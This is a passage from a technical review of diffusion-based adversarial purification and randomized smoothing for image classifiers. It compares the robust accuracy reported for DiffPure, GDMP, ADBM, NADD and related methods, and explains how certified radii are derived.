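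Worst-of-N accuracy hardly changed over the same range. For DiffPure it was 17.2% with ten purifications and 17.6% with 128, although Kassis and colleagues state that it consistently declines. Testing at every step had probably already found most of the images that could fail.

Du and colleagues measured 42.8% robust accuracy for DiffPure with 50 averaged purifications, which is between Kassis and colleagues' two majority-vote figures. The comparison is only approximate because Du and colleagues used the smaller WideResNet-28-10, a different set of images and PGD-style attacks that ran to the end. Together, the results suggest that DiffPure with voting or averaging has about 40% to 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this budget.

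### What randomness can contribute

A majority vote over a very large number of random purifications gives nearly the same answer every time, so the attacker no longer faces an unpredictable system. Any remaining robustness must come from the purification and the averaging.

Gao and colleagues (2022) describe a more general limit in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. The better a classifier tolerates the random changes, the less they protect it. Suppose that each image within the budget gets the same label on at least 95% of draws. An attacker can then work against one fixed draw, as if the system were deterministic. If that draw gives a wrong label, at least 95% of all draws probably give the same wrong label, and a few more purifications would confirm it.

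A defender needs a classifier that tolerates the randomness of purification on clean images but not on attacked ones. A classifier that changes its answer with every random draw would mislabel clean images too. DiffPure partly meets this requirement, since 46% of attacked images had mixed results across draws. This difference protects a system only while attackers get few attempts. After breaking 13 defences, Tramèr and colleagues similarly concluded that adding randomness rarely helps unless the designers have a principled reason for it.

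### Smooth perturbations under a perceptual limit

Kassis and colleagues then dropped the pixel budget. Their low-frequency attack makes smooth changes that neighbouring pixels share, and a perceptual distance limits how different the image may look. The attack adapts UnMarker, a method for removing watermarks from images. It minimises

$$\ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) + c\,\max\big\{d\big(x, h_\theta(x+\delta)\big) - \tau,\; 0\big\}.$$

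The first term is the true class's score after purification minus the highest score among the other classes, so it is negative when the classifier picks the wrong label. In the second term, $d$ is LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that a trained neural network extracts from them. This term is zero when the distance is below $\tau=0.05$ and grows steeply above it. The attack discards any result whose distance exceeds $\tau$.

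The function $h_\theta$ is a chain of filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. An ordinary blur uses the same weights everywhere and soon damages the edges of objects. In $h_\theta$, each pixel has its own weights, which the attacker optimises together with $\delta$, so the filters can alter a plain background while preserving outlines. Averaging alone can only mix colours already present nearby, but $\delta$ adds new ones, which the filters spread over the surrounding pixels.

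Each attack had to defeat a majority vote over 128 purifications on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 2.7% and 3.1% with two CIFAR-10 classifiers and to 0% with all three ImageNet classifiers. GDMP's accuracy was at most 0.4% on either dataset. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier didn't help; accuracy was 0.8%.

Smooth perturbations more likely survive purification because of the denoising than because of the added noise. As in the earlier Gaussian example, a purifier keeps most of a perturbation in directions where clean images vary a lot. Natural images vary mostly in smooth, large-scale patterns, so the purifier tends to preserve a smooth perturbation as if it were genuine content. Kassis and colleagues instead argue that the noise easily masks large changes to single pixels but not smooth changes. However, Gaussian noise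 is equally strong in every direction, so it hides a smooth perturbation as well as a rough one of the same Euclidean length.

These results aren't directly comparable with those for a pixel limit of 8/255. The low-frequency attack can change a pixel by any amount that keeps the image within the LPIPS limit, and Kassis and colleagues don't report how large the changes were. The drop from 47.7% to about 3% may therefore reflect larger perturbations as well as smoother ones. Adding a pixel limit to the low-frequency attack would help separate the two effects. Running the original attack on an adversarially trained classifier without a purifier would show whether other defences fail equally badly.

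The perceptual limit is also less reliable than a limit on a norm. LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attacker who optimises against it may find changes that people notice but that barely raise the LPIPS score. Kassis and colleagues took their threshold from earlier work on watermark removal and perceptual hashing. They printed sample images but ran no user study of their own.

The attack is, however, a reasonable test of security. Real attackers don't have to respect a pixel budget, and Nie and colleagues had promoted DiffPure partly for its robustness to StAdv, another attack without one. Kassis and colleagues report that StAdv with correct gradients can also defeat every purified system they tested, but it visibly ruins the pictures on ImageNet.

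### Comparison with adversarial training

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks adversarially trained classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. These classifiers are deterministic, so their robust accuracy is the same for one attempt, ten attempts or a vote. Wang and colleagues took two of them, trained with methods called AWP and TRADES, and added purifiers. The lowest CIFAR-10 accuracies under any of their four attacks at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 were:

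| System | AWP, average | AWP, worst-of-10 | TRADES, average | TRADES, worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 60.0% | 60.0% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| DiffPure | 51.8% | 35.2% | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| GDMP | 58.3% | 45.7% | 51.6% | 41.4% |

Both purifiers made both classifiers less robust, even when the attacker had only one attempt. Without a purifier, the classifiers were also more robust than DiffPure with an ordinary classifier, whose robust accuracy is best estimated at about 44% to 48% for one purification and 40% to 48% for a majority vote.

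The comparison gives purification an advantage because TRADES dates from 2019 and AWP from 2020, and Nie and colleagues had already cited a more robust adversarially trained classifier than either in 2022. Purification is still more accurate on clean images. DiffPure with a vote of ten scored 91.0%, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Nie and colleagues' comparison scored 86.8%.

Purification is slow, especially with many copies of each image. On an NVIDIA A100 GPU, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.3 seconds to purify one copy of a CIFAR-10 image, 6.5 seconds for ten copies and 26.5 for 128. An ImageNet image took about 7 seconds for one copy and 25 for eight. A classifier without a purifier takes a small fraction of a second.

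In these timings, purifying ten copies for a vote takes little longer than purifying one, because one small image leaves most of the processor idle. A busy service could use that spare capacity for other users' images. At the rate of the 128-copy run, one purification takes 0.2 seconds of processor time, so a vote of ten takes 2 seconds.

Evaluating the defence takes far more computation than deploying it. An attack step with 128 purifications takes 53 seconds, so an attack of 100 steps on each of 256 images would take almost 16 days on one processor if it never stopped early.

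## Guided, retrained and noisier purifiers

With a single purification, DiffPure has about 44% to 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Researchers have tried to raise this by steering the denoising towards the input, training the denoiser on attacked images, and adding more noise or purifying several times. Steering made the purifier much easier to attack. Retraining and repeated purification seem to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by five to nine points in their designers' own tests.

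### Guidance brings the perturbation back

Noise erases detail along with the perturbation. GDMP, a purifier from 2022, tries to preserve the content by comparing the image with the original input during denoising. Each step also moves the image down the gradient of a distance $d$ between the two. In general form,

$$x_{t-h} = F_t(x_t, z_t) - s_t\,\nabla_{x_t} d(x_t, x'),$$

where $F_t$ is the ordinary denoising step with noise $z_t$, $x'$ is the input and $s_t$ sets the strength of the guidance. If $d$ is half the squared Euclidean distance, the correction is $s_t(x' - x_t)$, a small move back towards the input. But the only input available is the attacked one, $x' = x + \delta$, so every step adds $s_t\delta$ to the image.

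Even weak guidance can undo much of the purification. Suppose each denoising step removes 4% of what remains of the perturbation. After 100 steps, 1.7% is left. If guidance also moves the image 1% of the way back to the input at each step, the remaining share settles at about $0.01/(0.04+0.01)$, or 20%. Guidance also restores genuine image detail in the same way, so it can raise clean accuracy while lowering robust accuracy.

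Lee and Kim found this pattern when they tested GDMP on CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 with two distance measures: mean squared error and structural similarity, which compares brightness, contrast and local pattern.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Mean squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

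The structural similarity version has the best clean accuracy and almost the same accuracy under BPDA as the other versions, so a defender who relied on BPDA would have chosen it. It gives almost no protection against the stronger attack. Its high clean accuracy suggests that the purifier returns an output very close to its input, including the perturbation.

Two other teams confirmed that GDMP is weak. For a single purification, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, measured 22.1% robust accuracy with a larger classifier, and Kassis and colleagues measured 19.5%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, report much higher robust accuracy, with 40.8% without guidance, 41.0% with mean squared error guidance and 38.2% with structural similarity guidance. Their unguided figure is close to Lee and Kim's, and the two studies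 disagree only about the guided versions. This could happen if the attack code omitted the gradients through the guidance, as Kassis and colleagues report that earlier checkpointing code did. Liu and colleagues also used a shorter attack, with 20 steps instead of 200.

### MimicDiffusion: guidance alone

MimicDiffusion, a purifier from 2024, starts from pure noise instead of a noised copy of the input, so the input affects the result only through guidance. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier.

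This figure depended on a missing derivative. The guidance term is itself a gradient, $\nabla_{x_t} d(x_t, x')$, so an attacker must differentiate a second time to find how the input affects it. Standard software doesn't keep the information needed for this unless the programmer asks for it. An attack that ignores the guidance still has some gradient to follow in GDMP, where the input also affects the output through the noised starting image, but it has none in MimicDiffusion.

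Kassis and colleagues included the second derivatives and ran AutoAttack at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, using 128 purifications both to average the gradient and to test the result. Accuracy fell to 25.8% by majority vote, and to 2.7% when one misclassified purification was enough to count as a failure. The majority-vote figure is the fairer comparison with the original 92.7%, because the stricter rule gives the attacker very many attempts.

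With the larger WideResNet-70-16 and a vote over 128 purified copies, robust accuracy was lower for purifiers that depended more on guidance: 47.7% for DiffPure, 32.8% for GDMP and 27.7% for MimicDiffusion.

### ADBM: training on the path from attacked to clean

DiffPure uses a denoiser trained on noised clean images, although it has to denoise noised attacked ones. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the denoiser for the second task and called the result an adversarial diffusion bridge model, or ADBM. Its training images follow a path that starts with the whole perturbation at noise level $t^*$ and ends with none of it:

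$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n + c_t\,\delta, \qquad c_t = \frac{\alpha_{t^*}(1-\alpha_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,(1-\alpha_{t^*})}.$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $n$ is standard normal noise and $\alpha_t$ is the value of $\alpha$ at time $t$. At $t=t^*$, $c_t$ equals $\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}$, the factor by which noising shrinks the perturbation in DiffPure. At $t=0$ it is zero. Li and colleagues derived the values in between from a practical requirement: the purifier must be able to compute each denoising step without knowing $\delta$. The loss is

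$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\,n + \frac{c_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\delta - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\Big\|^2.$$

When $\delta=0$, this is the ordinary diffusion loss. Otherwise the network has to predict both the noise and the perturbation, which together separate $x_t$ from the scaled-down clean image. At $t^*=0.1$ the extra term is $2.9\,\delta$, so a perturbation at the full budget adds 0.18 to the target for each pixel value, compared with noise of standard deviation 1.

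To make $\delta$, Li and colleagues denoise the training image in one step, pass the result to a frozen classifier and run three steps of PGD to raise the classifier's loss. They fix the noise and time $t$ throughout each training step, so they don't need to average over random draws. Removing the classifier, or leaving $t$ or the noise random, lowered robust accuracy from 47.7% to 44%, barely above the 42.2% of the purifier without retraining. The fine-tuning took 30,000 steps, about a tenth as many as the original training.

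A theorem bounds ADBM's expected error by a multiple of its training loss, and Li and colleagues conclude that a purifier with zero loss would remove perturbations perfectly. But the loss cannot reach zero, because noise makes it impossible to recover the clean image exactly, so whether retraining helps has to be tested experimentally.

Their attack used PGD with exact, checkpointed gradients, 200 steps and 20 purifications per step. Doubling the steps or the purifications made no real difference. ADBM had trained only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, so the test also included an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.0 and an $\ell_1$ budget of 12, which limits the sum of all absolute changes. The results on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-70-16 were:

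| System | Clean | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_1$ 12 | $\ell_2$ 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| GDMP | 93.2% | 22.1% | 28.7% | 35.7% |
| DiffPure, five steps | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM, five steps | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The figures for adversarial training come from AutoAttack, and that classifier also trained on about 50 million generated images. Nie and colleagues had claimed that purification copes better than adversarial training with unfamiliar types of attack, but they relied on approximate gradients. The claim holds here with exact gradients. The adversarially trained classifier does much better than purification on the attack it trained for, but much worse on the other two.

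ADBM's own gain is less certain. Both purifiers in this table used five deterministic denoising steps. With its original 100 random steps, DiffPure scored 45.8% under the same attack, only two points below ADBM, and scores vary by about that much between runs. ADBM matches or slightly beats the full DiffPure with a twentieth of the denoising steps, so its speed may be the more certain advantage.

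### Adversarial training of the denoiser

Liu and colleagues developed a similar method, adversarial denoising diffusion training. It alternates between two problems. Let $P_\theta(x'_t,t)$ be the denoiser's one-step estimate of the clean image. The first problem finds a perturbation that makes the classifier $g$ fail on this estimate, and the second adjusts the denoiser to recover the clean image anyway:

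$$\max_\delta\;\mathbb{E}\,L\big(g(P_\theta(x'_t,t)),y\big), \qquad \min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,\|x-P_\theta(x'_t,t)\|^2\Big].$$

Unlike ADBM, the method replaces part of the Gaussian noise with the perturbation instead of adding the perturbation on top:

$$x'_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\Big(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;n+\lambda_t\,\rho(\delta)\Big).$$

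The function $\rho$ makes the perturbation $\delta$ look more like Gaussian noise. It draws one random Gaussian value for each pixel value, then puts the largest where $\delta$ is largest, the second largest where $\delta$ is second largest, and so on. This preserves the ranking of the changes but not their sizes. Retraining without $\rho$ made the diffusion model worse at generating images, raising its FID from 3.2 to 13.6, while retraining with $\rho$ raised it only to 5.2.

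The weight $\lambda_t$ is small, about 0.09 at $t^*=0.1$, so the training perturbation is roughly half as long as one that uses the full $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

On CIFAR-10 at this budget, retraining raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 56.0% to 62.1% under PGD with 20 steps and 10 purifications per step, and from 48.9% to 55.8% with 200 steps and 20 purifications. Clean accuracy hardly changed. On ImageNet at 4/255, retraining raised robust accuracy under the longer attack only from 35.3% to 35.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger images may require a bigger model and more data.

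A control experiment with a smaller diffusion model and the shorter attack shows that the CIFAR-10 gain comes from retraining on perturbations aimed at the classifier. This raised robust accuracy from 47.3% to 51.5%, while retraining on clean images left it at 47.3% and retraining on perturbations that maximised the reconstruction error gave 47.0%. The guided denoiser HGD had also needed a loss based on the classifier. The perturbations need not come from the classifier that the purifier will protect, since retraining against one WideResNet also helped four other classifiers, including a vision transformer.

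The 62.11% in the comparison by Kassis and colleagues is for the retrained purifier. Replacing it with the figures for plain DiffPure removes most of the 14-point gap that they attribute to faulty gradients.

### Purifying eight times

A defender can also purify an image several times in a row. Lee and Kim found that each extra round raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. They got the best results by adding less noise in the early rounds. Their schedule for CIFAR-10 has four rounds with 30 forward steps of noise, then two with 50 and two with 125. The system averages ten runs of the whole sequence.

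The Gaussian example from the discussion of DiffPure suggests why several rounds can be better than one, at least when the score is exact. A share $\kappa$ of the perturbation survives each round, so the shares multiply. In directions where clean images vary a lot (standard deviation 1), the eight rounds preserve 64% of any difference, about the same as the 66% preserved by one round with 200 steps of noise. In directions where they vary little (standard deviation 0.1), the eight rounds leave less than 0.001% of the perturbation, while the single round leaves 2%.

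The measured gains over DiffPure were:

| Dataset and classifier | Budget | DiffPure | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 46.8% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 51.1% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers), WideResNet-28-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 34.3% | 49.7% |
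| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 38.7% | 42.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, clean accuracy stayed at about 90%, probably because of averaging over several runs. In a separate test, this averaging raised clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same.

The robust accuracies rely on surrogate gradients, which are harder to trust here. The CIFAR-10 schedule has 470 denoising steps, too many for ordinary backpropagation, so the attack used a shorter process to approximate the gradients. In earlier tests with three and five rounds of purification, Lee and Kim's attack worked best when it modelled only two and three rounds, respectively. If the gradients were accurate, modelling the whole defence should not weaken the attack, so these attacks may have missed adversarial examples. Exact gradients would show whether they did, and checkpointing makes them possible to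 compute, though slowly.

### NADD: more noise with a moving target

*NADD* (January 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure and uses a new form of guidance to preserve the content. It also injects extra noise during denoising. At each step it blends the ordinary denoising result $\tilde{x}$ with a target near the input:

$$x_{\text{next}} = (1-w)\,\tilde{x} + w\,(x'+u).$$

The vector $u$ has a random direction and a random length between two limits, so the target lies in a ring around the input. This is meant to avoid GDMP's mistake of pulling the image too close to an attacked input. The weight $w$ shrinks during denoising and reaches zero before the end.

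But the target $x'+u$ still contains the whole perturbation, and the random offset $u$ is nearly perpendicular to it. For a CIFAR-10 image, the offset's component along the perturbation is typically only about 1/55 of the offset's length. The ring therefore doesn't prevent guidance from restoring the perturbation. Switching the guidance off early is more likely to help, because the last denoising steps can then remove some of what the guidance restored.

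A theorem in the paper gives little support for the ring. It guarantees that the image stays outside the inner limit with probability at least $1/(2\sqrt{2\pi}N)$, where $N$ is the number of time steps, which is 0.5% for 38 steps. The theorem also covers only inner limits below 0.005, while a perturbation of 4/255 on a 256 by 256 colour image has a Euclidean length of about 7.

The paper claims 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, 2.07 points above the previous best. That margin is consistent with a previous best of 42.15%, which Lee and Kim obtained with eight rounds of purification. But they used PGD with averaged gradients, which is usually a stronger attack than AutoAttack on randomised purifiers. Even if the attacks were equally strong, the difference is about one standard error for Lee and Kim's 512 images.

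NADD's speed is a clearer advantage. It needs 29 denoising steps and 1.1 seconds per ImageNet image on an NVIDIA H100 processor, while the eight-round schedule needs 620 steps and 47 seconds. The short process also makes it possible to compute exact gradients. The paper's PGD attack on ImageNet ran for only 20 steps, so a longer attack would be a useful test. Du and colleagues used 50 steps and exact gradients to reduce DiffPure's accuracy to 24%.

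### Purifying for a robust classifier

Adding a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier usually makes it less robust. The drop from 69.0% to 58.2% that Lee and Kim measured, mentioned in the discussion of DiffPure, was for a strong classifier of this kind. A weaker one, trained with TRADES, lost less, falling from 55.3% to 54.0% with 100 forward steps of noise and to 51.5% with 200.

A likely reason is that both defences address the same weakness. An ordinary classifier reacts to changes in directions where natural images hardly vary, and the purifier removes those changes. Adversarial training already makes the classifier less sensitive to them, so the purifier has little left to remove, but it still erases detail and adds random errors.

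Crude denoising may explain part of the loss, since Lee and Kim used only five denoising steps in this test. When Li and colleagues used five random steps with an ordinary classifier, clean accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 90.5% for 100 steps. In the DiffHammer tests, however, DiffPure and GDMP also made adversarially trained classifiers less robust.

### Which gains other teams have tested

Several teams have attacked GDMP, and Kassis and colleagues have attacked MimicDiffusion. Both purifiers were weaker than plain DiffPure. The robust accuracies for ADBM, the adversarially trained denoiser, the eight-round schedule and NADD come from their designers' own attacks.

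The designers' results for plain DiffPure give some indication of how strong their attacks were. Li and colleagues measured 45.8%, and Liu and colleagues measured 48.9% with their longer attack. Independent teams using exact gradients got between 43.5% and 48.1%. Both attacks were therefore about as strong as the best available, which makes the gains from retraining fairly credible on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim's 46.8% for DiffPure is also consistent with these results, but it is little evidence of how well their surrogate handles eight rounds.

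### One attack, many purifiers

An attacker may not need access to the target purifier. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked one purifier and tested the resulting images on eight others, without querying those others or using their gradients. The purifier they attacked was a diffusion model with 150 forward steps and only three denoising steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. They used plain PGD with 40 steps, averaging over five purifications at each step.

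The eight targets were a mean filter, Gaussian noise followed by a filter, JPEG compression, DiffPure, MimicDiffusion and three newer diffusion purifiers. All protected the same ordinary ResNet-50. The test used 500 ImageNet-style images that every system had classified correctly before the attack. At $\ell_\infty$ 4/255, the adversarial images fooled the targets 80.4% of the time on average.

The three simple purifiers don't account for this average. If the average weights all eight purifiers equally, the five diffusion purifiers would still have failed on about 69% of images even if the attack had always succeeded against the other three. Lee and Kim's direct attack on DiffPure at the same budget reduced accuracy from 71.5% to 38.7%, a loss of only 46% of the correctly classified images. The two tests used different images, but the difference is another sign that 38.7% was too high.

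Wang and colleagues looked for a common weakness by adding random noise to images and recording where each purifier's output changed. Filters, compression and diffusion models remained sensitive in similar parts of the image, and stronger purifiers had fewer sensitive pixels. This fits the finding that attacks on weak purifiers transferred poorly to strong ones, since such attacks can rely on pixels that a stronger purifier would clean. Theory also suggests that diffusion purifiers share weaknesses. The training data and noise level completely determine the ideal denoiser, so well-trained denoisers should approximate the same function.

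The study compares its attack with BPDA, which it describes as ineffective against diffusion purifiers because BPDA treats the purifier as the identity function. GDMP's three versions score almost the same under BPDA but very differently under PGD, so evaluating a purifier with BPDA can be misleading.

Because attacks can transfer between purifiers, it is risky to rely on a secret purifier or to switch between several at random, as MagNet's designers had proposed for autoencoders. The attacker in this study had the large advantage of knowing the classifier behind every purifier. Wang and colleagues kept the classifier fixed to isolate the effect of the purifier, and argue that sharing it doesn't guarantee transfer, since attacks on weak purifiers often failed to transfer. The 80.4% therefore applies to a private purifier in front of a public classifier, and transfer could be much lower if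 the classifier were private too.

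## Denoisers with a proven radius of robustness

Every robust accuracy in the preceding sections is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. Randomised smoothing gives a lower bound. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A theorem gives a Euclidean distance within which no perturbation can change that label. Denoisers help by making the noisy copies easier to classify.

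### From votes to a radius

Let $h$ be any classifier and $n$ a vector of independent standard normal values. The smoothed classifier $G$ returns the label that $h$ is most likely to give a noisy copy of $x$:

$$G(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr_n\big[h(x+\sigma n) = c\big].$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if this label has probability at least $p > 1/2$, then $G$ gives the same label to every image $x+\delta$ with

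$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Earlier proofs for the same procedure had given smaller radii.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
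3. From the count, compute a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If $\sigma = 0.25$ and 95,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat", the lower bound on $p$ is 0.948. $\Phi^{-1}(0.948)$ is 1.62, so the certified radius is $0.25 \times 1.62 = 0.41$. With 60,000 votes for "cat", the radius would be 0.06, and with 99,000 it would be 0.57.

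Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same vote, the certified radius is only 3.81 times $\sigma$, or 0.95 when $\sigma = 0.25$, because that many copies cannot prove that $p$ is exactly 1. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to 4.35 times $\sigma$, so large radii require strong noise.

### Why no attack within the radius can succeed

A perturbation $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations without changing its shape. How many votes this costs depends on where the decision boundary of $h$ lies. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the worst case: of all classifiers that give the winning label to a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that loses most votes when the cloud moves. Its decision boundary is flat and at right angles to $\delta$, and the winning label keeps a share

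$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

of the votes. This is more than half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 moves the cloud by 1.2 standard deviations and leaves "cat" with at least 66% of the votes.

The bound already covers the worst possible network, so knowing the weights, computing exact gradients or having unlimited time doesn't help an attacker. Gradient masking doesn't matter either, because the certificate doesn't depend on an attack failing.

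With these settings, sampling leaves at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius within which $G$ is not robust. *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that this rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that a lower error rate would take significantly more noisy copies. In the example, however, cutting the permitted error from 0.1% to 0.0001% with the same number of copies shrinks the radius only from 0.406 to 0.403. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to the error rate.

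A deployed system can only approximate $G$ with a vote over finitely many noise samples. An attacker who cannot change the winner may still bring the vote close to a tie, which forces the system to abstain. The noise must also be fresh and secret, since an attacker who knew the exact samples could tailor the perturbation to them.

### Putting a denoiser before the classifier

An ordinary classifier performs badly on noisy images, so $p$ is small and the certificates are poor. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, kept an ordinary classifier $g$ and put a denoiser $f$ in front of it:

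$$h(x+\sigma n) = g\big(f(x+\sigma n)\big).$$

The theorem holds for any $h$, so it applies unchanged to this combination. Unlike other purifiers, the denoiser here has to remove only Gaussian noise, which it was trained to do, while the theorem guarantees robustness to adversarial perturbations within the proven radius.

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. Some learned to minimise the squared error between the denoised image and the clean one. Others minimised a "stability" loss,

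$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(g(f(x+\sigma n)),\, \hat y(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\hat y(x)$ is the label that $g$ gives the clean image. The classifier's weights stay fixed. Stability-trained denoisers left strange artefacts in the pictures but gave better certificates.

The standard measure is certified accuracy at radius $r$, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, adding a denoiser raised the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 4% to 33%, compared with 52% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25, the corresponding figures for a ResNet-110 were 7%, 56% and 59%.

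The defender doesn't need access to the classifier's weights. When Salman and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 denoiser using 14 substitute classifiers, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 45%. They also certified predictions from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai's commercial image-recognition services, using 100 noisy copies of each of 100 images. At 99.9% confidence and $\sigma = 0.25$, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.38, and only if every copy gets the same label.

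### One step of a diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a published diffusion model. Smoothing produces $x + \sigma n$, while a diffusion model expects $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n$. Multiplying the first by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ makes the images match, and the noise matches too if

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}.$$

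The defender picks the time $t$ that satisfies this equation. These models use pixel values between $-1$ and 1, so noise of $\sigma$ on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes $2\sigma$ in the equation. For $\sigma = 0.25$, this gives $\alpha_t = 0.8$. On DiffPure's noise schedule for CIFAR-10, that means $t = 0.14$, which adds somewhat more noise than DiffPure's usual $t = 0.1$.

The network then runs once. Subtracting its noise estimate gives an estimate of the whole clean image, which goes to an ordinary classifier.

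By the same rule, a majority vote over DiffPure runs is a form of randomised smoothing, since the theorem also allows $h$ to be random. At $t^* = 0.1$, DiffPure's noise corresponds to $\sigma = 0.17$. At 99.9% confidence, ten unanimous votes would certify a radius of 0.0005, 128 would certify 0.28, and 100,000 would certify 0.65. The tests of repeated purification took votes over only a few runs, so their results came with almost no guarantee.

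On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 images and a large transformer classifier, BEiT. Certified accuracies by $\ell_2$ radius were:

| System | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom denoiser, Salman and colleagues | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| One diffusion step, Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Best earlier system of any kind | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

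Carlini and colleagues' results beat those of classifiers trained specially for smoothing only at radii 0.5 and 1.0, although they claim a lead up to radius 2. Each figure is also the best result from three noise levels, and a deployed system has to choose one level. With $\sigma = 1$, the system has a certified accuracy of 13.1% at radius 3, but its clean accuracy is 60.0% and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is only 50.0%.

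On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 noisy copies per image and a vision transformer, certified accuracy was 76.7% at radius 0.25, 63.0% at 0.5, 45.3% at 0.75 and 32.1% at 1.0. The transformer's training data included a much larger dataset, which accounts for some of this accuracy. A WideResNet-28-10 trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7% at radius 0.5, and fine-tuning it on denoised images raised that to 63.8%.

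Diffusion models probably beat custom denoisers because they train on many noise levels. Carlini and colleagues trained one model only on noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and another on the full range, then tested both on images with noise of 0.5. The classifier labelled 60.1% of images correctly when the first model denoised them and 72.3% when the second did.

### Why one step beat many

Diffusion models usually need many steps to produce a realistic picture, but classifiers did better on images denoised in a single step. Carlini and colleagues explain that the network already has all the available information about the image at the first step, and that each later step of the usual random process destroys some of it by adding fresh noise. Images denoised in many steps look sharper, but some of their detail is invented and can belong to another class.

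The earlier example with only two clean images, $-1$ and $+1$, shows how random denoising can reduce accuracy. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a noisy value of 0.1 came from $+1$ with probability 69%. One-step denoising returns the average, 0.38, which a classifier that separates the classes at 0 labels as $+1$, and this label is correct 69% of the time. Random denoising returns $+1$ on 69% of runs and $-1$ on the rest, so its result matches the true value only 57% of the time.

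Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler with 18 steps. It beat one-step denoising at every noise level, so the number of steps is not in itself the problem. At $\sigma = 1$ on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 53.8% with the WideResNet and from 50.8% to 54.0% with the transformer. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) criticizes multi-step denoising for accumulating errors, but this result suggests that the fresh noise does more of the harm. The deterministic sampler does require much more computation, because it runs the diffusion network 35 times for each noisy copy.

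### Many reverse runs and a vote

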